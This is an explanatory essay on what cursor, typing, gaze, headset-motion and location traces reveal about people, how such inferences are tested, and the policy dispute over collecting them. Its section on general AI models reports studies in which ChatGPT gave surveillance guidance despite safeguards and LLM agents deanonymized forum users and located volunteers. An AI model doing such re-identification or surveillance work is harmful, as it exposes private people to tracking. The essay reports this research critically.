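# What cursor movement, gaze and location data reveal about people, and the dispute over collecting them

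## How an inference is made from a trace, and how to judge it

Passive behavioural data are records a device makes of low-level actions, such as cursor positions, key timings, eye movements or places visited, without the person deliberately entering anything. A trace is a sequence of these records from one person over time. Computers, phones, headsets and cars produce traces as a by-product of normal operation. For example, a web page needs the cursor's position to respond to a click, and a navigation app needs the phone's location to give directions. Software can also use a trace to estimate things the person never disclosed, such as age, illness, mood or name. Much of the dispute over collecting traces is about how accurate these estimates are, which varies greatly between kinds of data.

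### The records and who keeps them

Websites collect cursor traces mainly through analytics scripts, such as Microsoft's Clarity, which site owners add to their pages. According to Microsoft's *About Clarity*, the script captures mouse movements, clicks and scrolls without noticeably affecting the site's speed. Microsoft lists a time, an event type and a few event-specific fields for each interaction. The site owner can then replay the visit, a practice known as session recording.

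*Exposed* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) matched a month of browsing by 1,132 US adults, from June 2022, with automated scans of the sites they visited. It found that 89.7% visited at least one site with a session-recording script, though such sites made up only about 3% of the average person's visits. The scripts can record more than movement. *Every Keystroke You Make* (2025) recounts earlier research that found them collecting email addresses, phone numbers and chats on hospital websites. These findings don't show how often anyone infers a trait from a recording. Kuric's *How To Harness Mouse Interaction Data For Practical Machine Learning Solutions* recommends cursor data to businesses but concedes that companies rarely disclose what they do with theirs.

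A virtual reality headset has to track its wearer in order to draw the scene. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual data stream as 18 numbers, recorded 60 to 144 times a second, that give the position and orientation of the head and both hands. In a multiplayer game, the application sends this stream to a server, which passes it on to other players' headsets so that they can draw the person's avatar. Strangers in the same game could therefore collect the data too.

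Cars and phones also collect location data. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that General Motors had collected drivers' precise location and driving behaviour, "sometimes as often as every three seconds", and sold both to third parties without the drivers' consent. Phone apps supply location data to data brokers, companies that buy, combine and sell personal data on people who are not their customers. Employers can install logging software on work computers and make its use a condition of the job.

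The raw records are dull to look at. A few rows of a cursor log might read as follows (the numbers are invented, and y counts downwards from the top of the screen):

| Time (ms) | x (pixels) | y (pixels) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 300 | move |
| 150 | 430 | 340 | move |
| 300 | 490 | 420 | move |
| 600 | 490 | 420 | click |
| 750 | 520 | 380 | move |

Other traces have a similar form. A keystroke log may hold only the times when keys are pressed and released, without the letters. A gaze log holds the coordinates of the point where the eyes rest, and sometimes pupil size. A location log needs little more than a device number, a time, a latitude and a longitude.

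### From rows to a guess

The older way to make a guess from such rows is to compute features, which are measurements an analyst has chosen in advance. In the log above, the cursor covers 50 pixels in the first 150 milliseconds, a speed of about 333 pixels a second, and then 100 pixels in the next 150, at twice the speed. It rests for 300 milliseconds before the click. The whole path is 200 pixels long, while a direct line from the first point to the last would be 144, and the ratio of the two (1.39) measures how straight the movement was. Curvature is calculated from the change of direction between steps, which is zero between the first two steps and about 106 degrees at the click. Kuric lists more than twenty such measures, including jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

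The features of a long recording then need to be summarized. For headset data, Nair and colleagues started from an earlier method that takes the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each of the 18 streams. This turns a recording of any length into 90 numbers that a standard statistical model can use.

The newer method feeds the raw rows to a neural network, which learns its own features during training. Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification*, gave their networks 20-second, 300-frame stretches of headset movement. They first converted hand positions to positions relative to the head, because a network could otherwise have learned where in the room each person stood. It isn't clear in advance which method will do better. Nair and colleagues got by far their best results from hand-made features and decision trees,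 whereas Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021), in *My Mouse, My Rules*, got better results from raw cursor rows than from features.

Either way, the model needs labels, the correct answers it learns from. Labels for name or age are easy to get, but those for health mostly come from questionnaires. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, a 2026 review of 65 studies that tried to infer health from phone data, found that 63% used clinical rating scales and 14% used diagnoses confirmed by a clinician. A model trained on questionnaire labels learns to predict questionnaire answers, so it repeats the questionnaire's errors.

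Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Testing then runs the model on data held back from training and compares its predictions with the labels there. The held-back part is often tiny. *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* enrolled 405 people, but excluding iPhone users and people with too few days of data left 217, of whom 43 or 44 were in the test set. With a test set that small, one more or one fewer correct prediction changes the accuracy by over two percentage points.

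### Re-identification, trait inference and state inference

The same procedure serves three purposes, and each calls for its own kind of test.

Re-identification links an unnamed trace to a known person. The model must already have been trained on some of that person's data, so a fair test uses new recordings of people in the training set, preferably from another day. Nair and colleagues tested their model on whole playing sessions kept out of training, and it identified the right player out of 55,541 in 94% of cases from 100 seconds of movement. Accuracy can fall as the recordings age. Frizzo and colleagues cite a 2023 field study by Liebers and colleagues in which it dropped from 86% to 71%.

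Trait inference estimates a lasting attribute, such as sex, personality or a chronic illness. It must be tested on people with no data in the training set, for reasons explained below.

State inference estimates a passing condition such as stress or fatigue. Its labels have to include both tense and calm hours from the same person, because otherwise the model may only learn which people tend to be tense. Testing on a person's later data is enough if the model will be used only on that person, but a model meant for new people has to be tested on people who were not in its training data.

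Evidence that a trace reveals one of these is easy to mistake for evidence that it reveals another. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traces the origins of the 128 datasets in a standard benchmark for classifying time series. Some came from an experiment on whether airway pressure in pigs could reveal internal bleeding, which is a state. In the benchmark, the task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the trace. A perfect score would show that pigs can be re-identified from their traces, but not whether the traces reveal bleeding.

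A model built for one purpose can also serve another. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of models that log people in by their gaze, voice, typing or walk. The classifiers identified gender correctly up to 78% of the time from gaze and up to 69% from typing, although nobody had designed the login models to encode it.

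### What the scores mean

Accuracy, the share of guesses that are right, means little without the base rate, which is how common the attribute is among the people tested. The base rate determines how well someone could score by guessing without any data. Khan and colleagues compare their results with 50%, the score expected from a coin toss. But the dataset behind the 69% for typing contained 60 men and 39 women, so answering "man" every time would be right for about 61% of them. If the people in the test had the same mix, the model improved on that guess by about eight percentage points, compared with 19 over a coin toss.

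This gets worse when an attribute is rare. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, tried to identify students with symptoms of depression from phone data. Of 38 students, 7 scored above the questionnaire's cut-off. The model flagged three students, one of them correctly, and missed the other six who were above the cut-off. It was right about 30 of the 38 students (79%), whereas declaring every student healthy would have been right about 31 (82%).

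One way around the problem is to use the AUC (area under the curve). Most models output a score, and someone else decides how high it must be to count as a yes. The AUC does not depend on that cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the base rate does not affect it, the AUC is useful for comparing studies but is a poor guide to what happens when someone acts on the output. Alve's student model had an AUC of 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.86, which ranges from worse than guessing to quite good.

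For attributes that come in degrees, such as extraversion or the severity of a symptom, researchers often report the Spearman correlation (ρ), which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. With n people and no ties, and with d as the difference between a person's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a model ranks five people 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 when their true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Four of them are off by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation ρ is 0.8. A value that high would be remarkable for a trait inferred from behaviour. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a ρ of 0.3 means that the model puts two random people in the right order about 60% of the time.

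### When the same person is in training and test

All of these scores are unreliable if samples from the same person appear in both the training and test sets. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) explain why in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, using four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres a second; two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, so a model tested on someone who wasn't in its training data is right about half the time. But if there are ten recordings of each person and all forty are shuffled before being split, the model is trained and tested on the same people. It learns that the person who walks at exactly 0.4 metres a second is healthy, and so classifies that person's remaining recordings correctly. It does the same for the other three, reaching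 100% accuracy by matching each person to their diagnosis without learning anything about Parkinson's disease.

The effect is just as clear in real recordings. Saeb and colleagues used phone-sensor data from 30 people to train models to distinguish walking, sitting, climbing stairs and other activities. With shuffled recordings, the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When the models were tested on people who weren't in the training data, the error was 27% with two people and fell to around 7% with all 30. They then reviewed 62 papers that predicted medical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and found that 28 (45%) used shuffled recordings. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13% in the papers that tested on unseen people.

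That warning came in 2017, but the practice has continued. Swelam and colleagues found some overlap between training and test data in 41 of their 128 benchmark datasets, and could not check the sources in many others. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies on handwriting and drawing, found only four that explicitly reported using different people for training and testing. Overlap can also be accidental. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wrist-movement sensors, reports that a test participant in one public dataset was a byte-for-byte copy of a training participant under another number. Every model the team trained recognised that participant's activities best, with 88% to 100% accuracy, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five people in the test.

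Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, replied that testing on unseen people leaves an important problem unsolved. When people differ greatly from one another, removing a person entirely may leave too little in the training data that resembles them, so the test can overstate the error. A gap between the two scores would then partly reflect a badly fitted model. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, devised a way to check whether a model is recognising individuals. They swap the diagnoses between people at random, keeping all of one person's recordings under the same reassigned diagnosis, and train again on shuffled recordings. The labels are now unrelated to the disease, so if the AUC is still well above 0.5, the model must be recognising individuals. Little's objection seems to have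 limited force for a website that wants to profile first-time visitors, because the model has no earlier data on them and faces the same difficulty in real use. It matters more for small studies, because thirty or fifty people cannot represent a population.

Small studies have another weakness, which testing a model on people it was not trained on does not fix. A few dozen people can yield thousands of recordings, and counting each recording as independent evidence makes the results look more certain than they are. Alve simulated studies in which there was no effect to find. A standard significance test that treated every stretch of recording as independent gave false positives in 70% to 80% of them, compared with the accepted rate of 5%, and increasing the number of participants from 20 to 80 did not help. Trying eight models and testing only the best one against chance gave false positives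 in 24% of cases; repeating the whole search on scrambled labels reduced this to 4%.

A model that works in one study may work less well elsewhere. Kuric reports that a different mouse, or the same mouse with different settings, changes most of the measured features and can make predictions worse. A model developed and tested on only one laboratory's equipment has not been checked for this problem. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, reports that 2% of passive-sensing studies had any external validation, meaning a check on data from somewhere else.

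### What a score means for one person and for a group

Suppose a model passes these checks and is right for 70% of the people who have some attribute and 70% of those who do not. Its owner runs it on 1,000 people, 10% of whom have the attribute. The model correctly flags 70 of the 100 people who have it and wrongly flags 30% of the 900 who do not, which is 270 people. Of its 340 flags, 70 are correct, or about 21%.

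With b for the base rate, s for the share of people with the attribute whom the model flags, and c for the share of people without it whom it leaves alone, the general rule is:

share of flags that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

The same model gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | People flagged out of 1,000 | Flagged correctly | Share of flags that are right |
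|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| 10% | 340 | 70 | 21% |
| 1% | 304 | 7 | 2% |

Studies often recruit patients and healthy people in similar numbers, which puts them near the top row of the table. In real use, patients usually make up a smaller share, as in the lower rows. Alve's other dataset, of wrist movements from 23 patients with depression and 32 healthy people, gave a strong AUC of 0.93, and 17 of the 22 people flagged were patients (77%). If the same shares of patients and healthy people were flagged in a population where 10% had depression, only about a third of the flags would be right.

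The 70% model is therefore close to useless for a decision about one person. An insurer or employer that acted on its flags would be wrong about four in five of the people flagged, and would still miss 30 of the 100 who have the attribute. At a base rate of 10%, a flag would be more likely true than false only if the model were right for more than 90% of people with the attribute and more than 90% of people without it.

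The same list is still useful to an advertiser. Leiva and colleagues observe that marketing companies care more about sorting customers into groups than about any one customer's exact age. The 340 flagged people include 70 with the attribute, while 340 people chosen at random would include about 34. To reach 70 such people at random, the advertiser would have to show the advertisement to about 700. With the list, it wastes 270 advertisements on people without the attribute, whereas an insurer would wrongly treat those 270 people as having it.

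## The case for protecting the raw data

Some researchers argue that traces deserve strict protection from the moment a device records them, whatever purpose the company gives for collecting them. They say that people cannot see what their traces reveal or fully control the movements that produce them, and that whoever holds a trace can analyze it in new ways for as long as it exists. Researchers have developed this argument most fully for eye tracking.

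### What people cannot see or control

Liebling and Preibusch made an early version of this case at Microsoft Research in *Privacy Considerations for a Pervasive Eye Tracking World* (2014). They expected eye trackers to spread as webcams had, but thought users would find it harder to judge what eye trackers reveal. A webcam takes a picture, so people know roughly what it reveals, and video-call programs show callers their own image. They called gaze tracking "more opaque". A dot on the screen could show users where they are looking, but it would be distracting and wouldn't show what their gaze suggests about their health or sexual preference.

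Privacy protection in the United States depends largely on notice and choice, meaning that a company tells people what it collects and they accept or refuse. Liebling and Preibusch argue that gaze tracking undermines both, because companies have no effective way to tell users what their gaze reveals, and users cannot choose to withhold movements they do not control. The problem with notice extends to other traces, since a notice that lists "cursor position" is accurate but doesn't explain what someone might infer from it.

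Earlier surveys had found people less worried about eye tracking than about data such as their bank details. Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, suspected that the respondents had not known what gaze can reveal. They asked 1,015 people in the US and Germany how comfortable they would be with an assistant app, on a phone or augmented reality glasses, that could determine 11 things about them, including stress, depression and sexual preference. For most of these, comfort rarely reached the neutral point of the scale.

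That is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Every respondent heard about an inference, so there was no group with ordinary knowledge of eye tracking to compare them with. The questions were also worded as if the app could do what they described. Bozkir and colleagues recommend telling people how likely an inference is, not only that it is possible. They also found that people were more comfortable when the use they read about would benefit them, which counts against a rule that ignores purpose.

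The argument about control is strongest for the eyes. Liebling and Preibusch write that people can disguise their voices or change how they type, but that a fleeting glance is hard to prevent and a widening pupil is even harder. Deliberately controlling one's gaze is also tiring. Much of what gaze reveals comes from how the eyes move rather than what they look at. The argument is therefore weaker for typing. It is also weaker for location, because people choose most of the places they go, although few can avoid going home.

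### Information the function does not need

Liebling and Preibusch give the example of a car that watches the driver's eyes to warn of fatigue but also passes its observations to an insurer. This is secondary use, in which data collected for one stated purpose are used for another. Drivers who cover the tracker to prevent this also lose the fatigue warning.

*A-GE* (2026) describes an age check that uses six seconds of readings from a device's motion sensors to decide whether someone is above an age limit. It also tests what else those readings reveal. A model identified gender from them with 72.6% accuracy and an AUC of 0.807, but estimates of exact age had large errors, and the results for handedness were little better than guessing. The system keeps the raw readings on the user's device, which limits who could exploit them.

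Putting a trace to a new use can take very little work. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 papers on privacy and headset motion data, points out that a model trained to recognise people can often be retrained to predict gender by replacing the names in its training data with gender labels.

A company that keeps its recordings can do this years later, and so can anyone else who obtains them. Ibragimov and colleagues note that people who take traces from application logs, leaderboards or public datasets are hard to track down. One dataset, assembled from recordings that users had put online, covers 105,000 people. In *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) argue more generally that nobody can take back data once they are public, while methods of analysis improve and new datasets appear that can be matched against the old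 ones. They therefore want the burden of proof to fall on whoever releases the data. Their argument concerns public releases. A company that keeps traces to itself can still delete them, although it may sell or lose them first.

Altering traces after collection, for example by adding noise, may not be enough to protect people. Ibragimov and colleagues examined 50 papers on such defences and found that 26 tested them only against an attacker who did not know the data had been altered. Attackers who do know consistently succeed more often. Only three of the papers studied ways to protect people before the sensor records them, the only kind of defence that works against the headset's maker.

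### The review of eye-tracking studies

Much of the evidence for this view comes from *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?*, a 2020 review by Kröger, Lutz and Müller. Their summary, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Eye Tracking*, lists what eye tracking can reveal about a person: identity, gender, age, ethnicity, body weight, personality, drug habits, emotional state, skills, fears, interests and sexual preferences. It adds that some eye-tracking measures can reveal specific thought processes or help diagnose physical and mental illness.

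The review covers published experiments, patents and commercial products from fields such as neuroscience, psychology and medical informatics. It describes what others reported, without retesting any of it or combining the results into an overall accuracy figure. Many of the experiments tested for average differences between groups of people viewing material chosen by the experimenter. In some, people addicted to cocaine or alcohol paid more attention to pictures related to the drug than to neutral ones. In others, chess experts moved their eyes differently from novices.

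A real average difference can still be a poor guide to any one person. A headset maker would also need the wearer to look at suitable material, and would have to know what the wearer was looking at. Bozkir and colleagues point out that augmented reality glasses make it more likely that the maker would know this, because the glasses may film the surroundings continuously.

Some entries on the list have little to do with eye movement. Most trackers work by filming the eyes, so the review also includes what the camera picks up, such as skin colour, wrinkles and the texture of the iris. A log of gaze coordinates contains none of these, so a device that stores the video can reveal much more than one that stores only the coordinates.

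Kröger, Lutz and Müller stress the benefits of eye tracking and do not want to stop it. They argue that ordinary consumers cannot be expected to understand what modern analysis can extract, so the duty to inform and protect them falls mainly on technical experts, companies and government agencies. Because they doubt that companies will restrain themselves voluntarily, they ask for "strong regulatory incentives and controls" and an urgent check on whether existing safeguards prevent unwanted inferences. They also note that some attributes on their list are special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity, which EU law protects most strictly.

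Liebling and Preibusch had already asked lawmakers to give gaze data itself that kind of special protection. They also proposed giving applications less detail. An application could specify a region of the screen and receive a signal when the user looked at it, without receiving data on finer eye movements.

### Cheap inference with general AI models

Until recently, drawing inferences from personal data usually took technical skill, labelled examples or many hours of work. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) argues that large language models have put such inferences within reach of people with little technical expertise. Its examples are text and images. In April 2025, for instance, ChatGPT users found that it could often work out where an ordinary photograph had been taken. The paper also reports that only 5.8% of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016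 and 2025 dealt with inferring personal attributes. Safeguards in the products don't reliably prevent misuse. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded requests for help with various kinds of surveillance.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of identifying people from text. Their AI agents correctly named 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News (67%) from profiles with names and direct links removed, and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These users had all linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. The agents also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic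 had partly redacted and published, an example of the later analysis that Narayanan and colleagues had warned about. Lermen and colleagues do not think the agents found anything a skilled investigator would have missed, but the agents made identification cheaper.

The best evidence on movement data concerns location. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial location data around their real homes and workplaces. Using only public sources, AI agents named 18 of the 43 (42%) and gave a wrong name only once. The searches averaged $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. The researchers had found through their own searches that 25 of the 43 were identifiable, so the agents named 72% of the identifiable volunteers.

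Thees and colleagues compare this with a 2007 study in which Krumm tried to name 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS data and succeeded for about 5%. The two studies differ in country, participants and data, so comparing their success rates does not measure progress precisely. But Krumm attributed much of his failure to errors in converting coordinates into addresses and to gaps in the phone directory. Better maps and more personal information online can remove both obstacles, even if the GPS data stays the same.

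The Swiss result also has limits. The artificial traces included no real trips beyond home and work, so the study mainly shows how much those two addresses reveal. The volunteers were also fairly visible online, with 33 of the 43 named on a company website. Specialists designed and refined the system, so the study is better evidence that identification has become cheap than that a beginner could do it.

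The evidence for cursor, typing and gaze data is much thinner. *SensorPersona* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to describe the habits and character of 20 people from 1,580 hours of phone data. The data included speech and location, which are revealing in themselves. A separate neural network turned the raw motion readings into descriptions of activities, so the language models did not interpret those readings directly.

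In *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025), a language model estimated students' scores on a loneliness questionnaire from phone logs. With keyboard data and no worked example, its estimates were off by an average of 11.1 points on a scale that normally runs from 8 to 32. Always answering 20, the middle of the scale, would never be off by more than 12. One worked example reduced the average error to 6.4 points, which is still about what always answering 20 would give if scores were spread evenly across the scale. *From Gaze to Data* (2025) raises privacy concerns about feeding gaze data to generative AI models, citing what gaze can reveal about emotions and medical conditions. But the presence of this information in gaze data does not show that a general model can extract it.

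A plausible reason for the difference is that coordinates can be traced to an address, and then to web pages about it that a language model can read, while a cursor path offers nothing similar to look up. An AI agent could still write the software to train an ordinary classifier on cursor paths, which would save the cost of a programmer, but it would need labelled traces. None of these studies tests this approach.

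### Published correlations and practical risk

The main objection to protecting all raw data is that published correlations do not show what works in practice. Failed attempts are less likely to be published, and it is not clear that any single device could reproduce all the successful results. Kröger, Lutz and Müller concede that many of the methods they cite had only been tested in laboratories. They also note that a sudden change in pupil size can come from pain, arousal, anger or a change in the light.

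Research on headsets is also lopsided. Of the 62 papers on attacks that Ibragimov and colleagues counted, 49 studied how to recognise people. Eight covered health, eight demographics, seven mental states such as stress, and three behaviour or preferences. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, makes a similar complaint about re-identification in *Meet New "De-identification Deniers"* (2014). It accepts that removing names sometimes fails to protect people, but says press accounts of the research often overstate the findings or leave out important details.

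Defenders of strict protection have two replies. Kröger, Lutz and Müller suggest that some companies may already get better results than the published studies, because they have more data, money and expertise than academic researchers. That is reasonable, but it is a guess, since companies rarely disclose this work. The stronger reply is that proof of harm may come too late, because people cannot take back copies of their data or easily change how they move.

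How much weight this deserves depends on the trace and the inference. If a cursor trace contains almost no information about personality, better methods will not extract more from it, even after twenty years. But re-identification also depends on what other data the trace can be compared with, and the amount of that data keeps growing. Re-identification is also harder to reverse. As Thees and colleagues point out, once someone has put a name to a location trace, every later point in it records where that person was.

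## The case for regulating uses instead of data

People who favor regulating uses argue that a gaze trace has no effect by itself, so rules should apply to what someone infers from it and what they do with that inference. A law that treated every gaze trace as dangerous once recorded would burden a car's fatigue warning as heavily as the sale of the same trace to an insurer.

PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by the US president's council of science advisers, recommended that policy focus more on the actual uses of data and less on their collection and analysis. One reason was that data can look harmless when a device collects them, because the output of a single sensor may not be sensitive even when the combination of two or more is. According to *Report to the President*, a set of slides on the findings, neither the data nor the program causes harm alone, and use is the most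 technically feasible point to regulate.

Landau (2015) argued in *Science* that the older safeguards of notice and consent no longer fit, because information is collected in too many small pieces for notice to make much sense, and people face too many complicated decisions for consent to be realistic. Liebling and Preibusch had made nearly the same argument about gaze a year earlier, but they concluded that the raw data needed special protection.

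Regulating uses also suits companies that make money from data, because it leaves them free to collect it. In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, the security writer Schneier (2014) saw an organised campaign behind the idea. That is a reason to look closely at the argument, though it doesn't refute it.

### Solove's argument against lists of sensitive data

Many privacy laws give extra protection to data on a list of sensitive subjects, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The law professor Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls this approach a dead end. Software can infer sensitive facts from other data, so lawmakers have to decide whether those data count as sensitive too. If those data count, nearly all personal data become sensitive and most organisations are already breaking the law. If they don't, a company can get around the list by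 using unlisted data as a proxy.

A location log that shows weekly visits to a mosque reveals a person's religion, even though religion isn't recorded in it. A law that covers only explicit statements of religion would miss this. Broadening the law to cover everything that points to religion would bring in every location trace and probably many shopping receipts.

Solove concludes that lawmakers can learn nothing useful for regulation from the data alone. He argues that protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring the data. Because this includes the risk of collection, a rule based on his approach could still forbid companies to record something if the danger were great enough.

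The argument for regulating uses is weak where it assumes that most data reveal sensitive facts. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) answer Solove directly in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. They say the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything" rests on a poor research practice they call conceptual overfitting, in which developers use easily obtained data to infer something complicated, such as depression or political orientation, without explaining why the data should bear on it.

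One of their examples is a 2016 study by Olsen and Torresen that inferred emotions from a phone's motion sensor. The model first inferred how a person was moving, such as walking, and then inferred an emotion from that movement. The study used questionnaire answers as the correct labels. Errors in the first step carry over into the second. If each step were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only 64% of the time.

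A correlation can be useful for prediction even if nobody can explain it. Insurers in the United States often set premiums partly by credit score, on the assumption that people who handle money well also drive safely. A model that relies on an unexplained correlation isn't necessarily wrong, but there is less reason to expect it to work on other people or in other places.

If many claimed inferences fail, Solove's dilemma becomes less severe. Lawmakers could protect location histories strictly and cursor positions lightly, without the list of sensitive data growing to cover everything. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept, however, that AI undermines rules based on the type of data alone. They favour contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its setting. Judging a flow means considering whom the information is about, who sends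 it, who receives it, what type it is and under what conditions it is passed on. US health privacy rules already work partly this way, since they specify who may receive which health information and what recipients may do with it.

### A right to reasonable inferences

The most detailed proposal for regulating inferences comes from Wachter and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argue that European law gives people some control over the data a company collects but very little over what the company concludes from that data. Their example is a shopping trolley that senses what a customer puts in it and how fast the customer pushes it, and then suggests products. The trolley can influence the customer without anyone knowing who the customer is, so a law that protects only identifiable people may not apply.

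The right Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would cover "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. This applies whether a computer makes the decision alone or a person has the final say. They treat either condition as enough, but leave open whether the law should require both.

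Before using such an inference at scale, a company would have to justify it on these points:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant to the purpose or decision, and acceptable for it
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The duty would not apply to early experiments, since a company cannot show that a method is reliable without trying it. Part of the test is whether the benefit is in proportion to the damage to privacy or reputation, and Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want companies to judge that alone. Companies would also have to disclose what they intend to infer, how far they rely on proxies for sensitive attributes, and any link that people would not expect, such as a credit decision based on how someone clicks.

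When an illness is uncommon, most of the people a model flags may not have it, as with the 70% model described earlier, and an insurer would struggle to defend decisions based on those flags. An advertiser could show that the flags still improve its chance of reaching patients, but it would also have to explain why illness is an acceptable basis for targeting people, however accurate the flags are.

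Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, a person who disagreed with an inference could object to the company and supply more information. If the inference can be checked, such as a claim that Jessie owns a home, the company should correct it when shown proof that it is wrong. A prediction that Jade will default on a loan within five years can't yet be proved or disproved, but Jade could still argue that the data were irrelevant, incomplete or too invasive, or that the method was unreliable. The company would not have to change its mind, however, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want it to remain free to make its own decisions.

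That makes the right to object fairly weak, so most of the protection would have to come from the justification beforehand. A German law, no longer in force, set a precedent for such a duty. From 2010, it required companies that predicted people's creditworthiness to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, legally obtained data. They could not base a prediction on an address alone, and had to tell people if they used the address at all.

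Some philosophers deny that an inference can violate privacy. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* argues that people who give up their right to privacy over some information also give it up over whatever others infer from it. On that view, a case for regulating inferences has to rest on the harm done by the decisions that follow. The view also makes the moment of disclosure very important, and that is when, as Landau points out, people are least able to judge what they are agreeing to.

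### The benefits and who claims them

Regulating uses is worthwhile only if some of the uses are beneficial. Some of the benefits people claim for traces depend on inference much more than others do.

Navigation and hands-free control by gaze need location or gaze data, but they do not require guesses about a person's character or health. A map app has to locate the phone, and a headset that lets its wearer select a button by looking at it has to track where the eyes are pointing. Gaze control can be especially valuable to people who cannot use their hands. Companies that sell these products have an interest in promoting such uses, but users can easily see whether they work. Navigation and gaze control rely mainly on the current position, so a company has little reason to keep the data once it has given the directions or registered the selection.

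Login checks depend on re-identification. Someone who steals a password still types like themselves, so a bank can compare a visitor's typing with the account holder's earlier typing. If this works, banks save money and account holders are better protected. Security companies earn money by selling it. The stored pattern might also help someone recognise the account holder on a site where the account holder never logged in.

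IESE Insight's *How are you feeling?*, a business school article, recommends that companies use cursor data to detect fraud. It says that a small mouse movement or a moment's hesitation over an online form can suggest fraud. It also proposes using cursor movements to find web pages that frustrate customers, and promises lower costs and higher profits. Its author took part in the research, and so has a reason to emphasise its promise to potential business users. People also hesitate when they are looking for a document, so the harm to an honest applicant depends on how the company responds. Confirming an answer would take the applicant a few seconds, but a refused application could mean losing a loan.

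Claims about early signs of illness come mostly from researchers who develop the tests. Reece and Danforth compared the colours of people's Instagram photographs with their answers to a depression questionnaire, and suggested that the results could lead to earlier screening for mental illness. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that doctors diagnose depression from interviews, medical history and examinations as well as questionnaires. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018), a summary of Wachter and Mittelstadt's work, mentions that Facebook may be able to infer imminent suicide attempts and that other companies have used Facebook data to decide who can get a loan. Photographs and posts are not passive behavioural data, but any data that reveals illness raises the same choice between uses, since it can be used to warn a patient or to refuse them a loan.

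Stress feedback for workers is perhaps the clearest example. ETH Zurich's *Detecting stress in the office from how people type and click* describes a model that the university's researchers developed with 90 people doing simulated office work. They hope it will help employees notice stress before it becomes chronic. Jasmine Kerr, one of the researchers, says they do not want to "create a monitoring tool for companies". The article promotes the university's research, and the laboratory behind it is named after a Swiss insurer, Mobiliar. Nothing in the model would prevent a manager from seeing the scores. Whether a manager can see them depends on where the app sends them, and a rule on uses would govern that kind of choice.

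### Uses that outsiders cannot see

Outside researchers can often detect that a company is collecting data. Shen and colleagues, for example, found session-recording scripts by scanning websites. Such scans can't show what a site's owner later infers from the recordings. The purpose can also change while the data stays the same, as when a developer retrains a recognition model to predict gender.

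O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices* reports a related objection from Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy law scholar at Berkeley. He argues that if lawmakers drop limits on collection and let businesses decide which uses are harmful, businesses will collect everything. In *Deregulating Collection*, Nissenbaum (2017) also disputes the claim that society must give up such limits to get the benefits of data science.

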